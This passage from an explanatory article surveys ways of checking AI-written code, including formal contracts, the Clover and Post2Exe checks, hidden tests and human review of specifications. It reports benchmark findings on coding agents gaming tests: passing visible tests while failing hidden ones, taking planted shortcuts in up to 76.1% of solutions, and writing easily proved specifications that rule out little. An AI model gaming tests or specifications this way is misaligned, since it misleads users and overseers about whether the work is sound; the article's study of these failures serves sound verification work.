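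They argue that nobody can certify that either gap is closed for software in a changing world. They make an exception for cases like a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where a single equation states the whole requirement and there are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. Even then, a proof of the equation doesn't cover the circuit's timing or power use. The meeting-room program's contracts come close to stating the whole requirement for a list of valid bookings, but they omit clock changes during the day and bookings that run past midnight.

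*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests can overstate a program's quality. Agents built 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a reader for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each required feature separately, and the hidden tests combined them, as the task description said users would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows in separate queries, while a hidden test would do both in one query. A reference program for each task passed both sets of tests.

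Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. On the hidden tests, Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on how the system searched for improvements. The gap at the 90th percentile, which represents the worst runs, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only part of the variation. Giving the agents more rounds to improve their programs did not reliably reduce the gap.

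An agent could write every feature without trying to game the tests, fail to make two of them share data correctly, and so pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the whole gap between visible and hidden results as reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success instead of the goal behind it. For checked units, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. The visible tests correspond to checks on the units and the hidden tests to a check on the joined program, and a program can pass all the visible tests yet fail nearly half the hidden ones.

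Two benchmarks measured more directly how often models' final solutions score well without solving the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of such solutions, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. A prompt that stressed valid solutions lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

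These rates differ too much for either set to serve as a general estimate. They clearly depend on the choice of tasks, and a benchmark that plants shortcuts can measure how often models take them but not how often shortcuts exist in ordinary work. For real bug reports, Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found that 7.8% of the patches that had counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

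### Comparing three versions of the same program

One way to test a specification is to check whether it contains enough information to rebuild the program. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) requires three versions of each program: the code, its formal contract and a description in ordinary language. The program must pass six checks, two for each pair of versions. One is the usual proof that the code meets the contract, done by Dafny. In the other five, GPT-4 rebuilds one version from another, and the system compares the result with the original. It compares code by running both programs on sample inputs, contracts by using Dafny to prove them equivalent, and descriptions by asking GPT-4 whether they match.

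Suppose a correct merge function comes with the weak contract that requires only separate pairs. Clover hides names that could reveal a function's purpose, so GPT-4 would receive the contract without the function's name. It might then write a function that returns an empty list or only the first booking. Its outputs would differ from those of the real merge function, so Clover would reject the contract as incomplete. If the original code also returned an empty list, the outputs might match by accident. But code rebuilt from the description "merge the bookings that overlap" would return something else, so the program would fail that second comparison.

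Clover accepted 87% of the correct programs in its authors' collection and none of the deliberately wrong ones. It also found six incorrect programs in a collection written by others. This is a good balance for a filter, since rejecting a correct program mainly wastes time.

The programs were of textbook difficulty, however, and comparing outputs on sample inputs can miss differences that appear on larger inputs. Clover also assumes that the description allows only one result for each input. If the description doesn't say whether to merge touching bookings, GPT-4 may make the same choice each time, and all three versions would then agree on something the user never decided.

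### Running postconditions on wrong outputs

A second method tests the postcondition directly. Post2Exe, a check from the VeriContest benchmark, turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on outputs whose correctness is already known. It should accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. For bookings of (540, 630), (600, 675) and (780, 840), the two clauses of the merge contract give these results:

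| Output | `separate(result)` | `covered(result) = covered(bookings)` |
|---|---|---|
| [(540, 675), (780, 840)], the correct result | Accepts | Accepts |
| [] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [(540, 840)] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [(540, 630), (600, 675), (780, 840)] | Rejects | Accepts |

If either clause were missing, the contract would accept at least one wrong output. But the test depends on which wrong outputs are listed. Without the last row, it would not detect that the first clause was missing.

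Vempaty and colleagues ran Post2Exe and a comparison of preconditions on 1,316 of VCG's Rust programs, all of which had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed the full set of checks. Most of the others presumably had a faulty precondition or postcondition. A weak contract does no harm by itself if the code is correct, but it won't protect the program when a model later rewrites the code.

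### Keeping some tests hidden

Hidden tests don't require a formal specification, and SpecBench shows how much they can reveal. For this reason, Lorica (2026) recommends keeping some test cases out of the agent's development loop in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*. Krentsel and colleagues give similar advice.

Once the harness reports a hidden test's failure to the model, the model can write code for that particular case, so the final evaluation needs fresh tests. Hidden tests can also share the assumptions of the visible ones. The faulty database could have passed a thousand hidden tests if their data had been as predictable as the visible tests' data. The hidden tests therefore have to differ in kind from the visible ones, for example by using random values or by combining features that the visible tests treat separately.

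### Reviewing intentions instead of code

None of these methods can settle a question that the user hasn't answered. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a prototype developed with Microsoft Research, therefore moves human review from the code to the specification. The tool reads the existing code, asks the team questions and records the answers in ordinary language, for instance that only administrator accounts receive administrator access. Two people must approve this record. The tool then turns whatever it can into contracts for Verus, which checks the agent's code against them, and uses tests for the rest. If the specification contradicts itself, the tool asks the team to decide how to resolve the contradiction.

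GitHub Next introduced this review because a model that writes its own specification tends to produce statements that are easy to prove and rule out almost nothing. It has published no measurements of how well the tool works, and it labels its chart of how people's time would shift as illustrative. Errors can also enter when the approved text is turned into a Verus contract, and users may not catch them because the tool doesn't require them to know formal methods. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of model-written Verus specifications in which models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faults.

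There is better evidence that people can find such mistakes when the code is described in ordinary language. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, collected about 200 bugs each from Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two programmers judged that a reader could recognise 82% to 83% of them from a plain description of the code. Of these, 44% to 47% arose because the request left something unspecified. For example, a model might filter out records that the user expected to keep.

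Their system translates code into such a description mostly by fixed rules, because a model's free summary could leave out the detail that is wrong. A model then marks the lines that may not match the request, and the user confirms or corrects them. This raised the share of correct programs from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the setting. Part of that gain must come from users supplying information that the original request lacked. But the system also did better than three other methods that involve users, including one that asks for clarification before the model writes any code.

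Contracts reduce how much people have to review. For the meeting-room program, a reviewer would need to read the contracts of `report`, the parse unit and the format unit, and the definitions of `covered` and `separate`. The reviewer could skip the contracts for sorting, merging and finding free slots, because the proof of `report` would fail if any of those contracts guaranteed too little or assumed too much.
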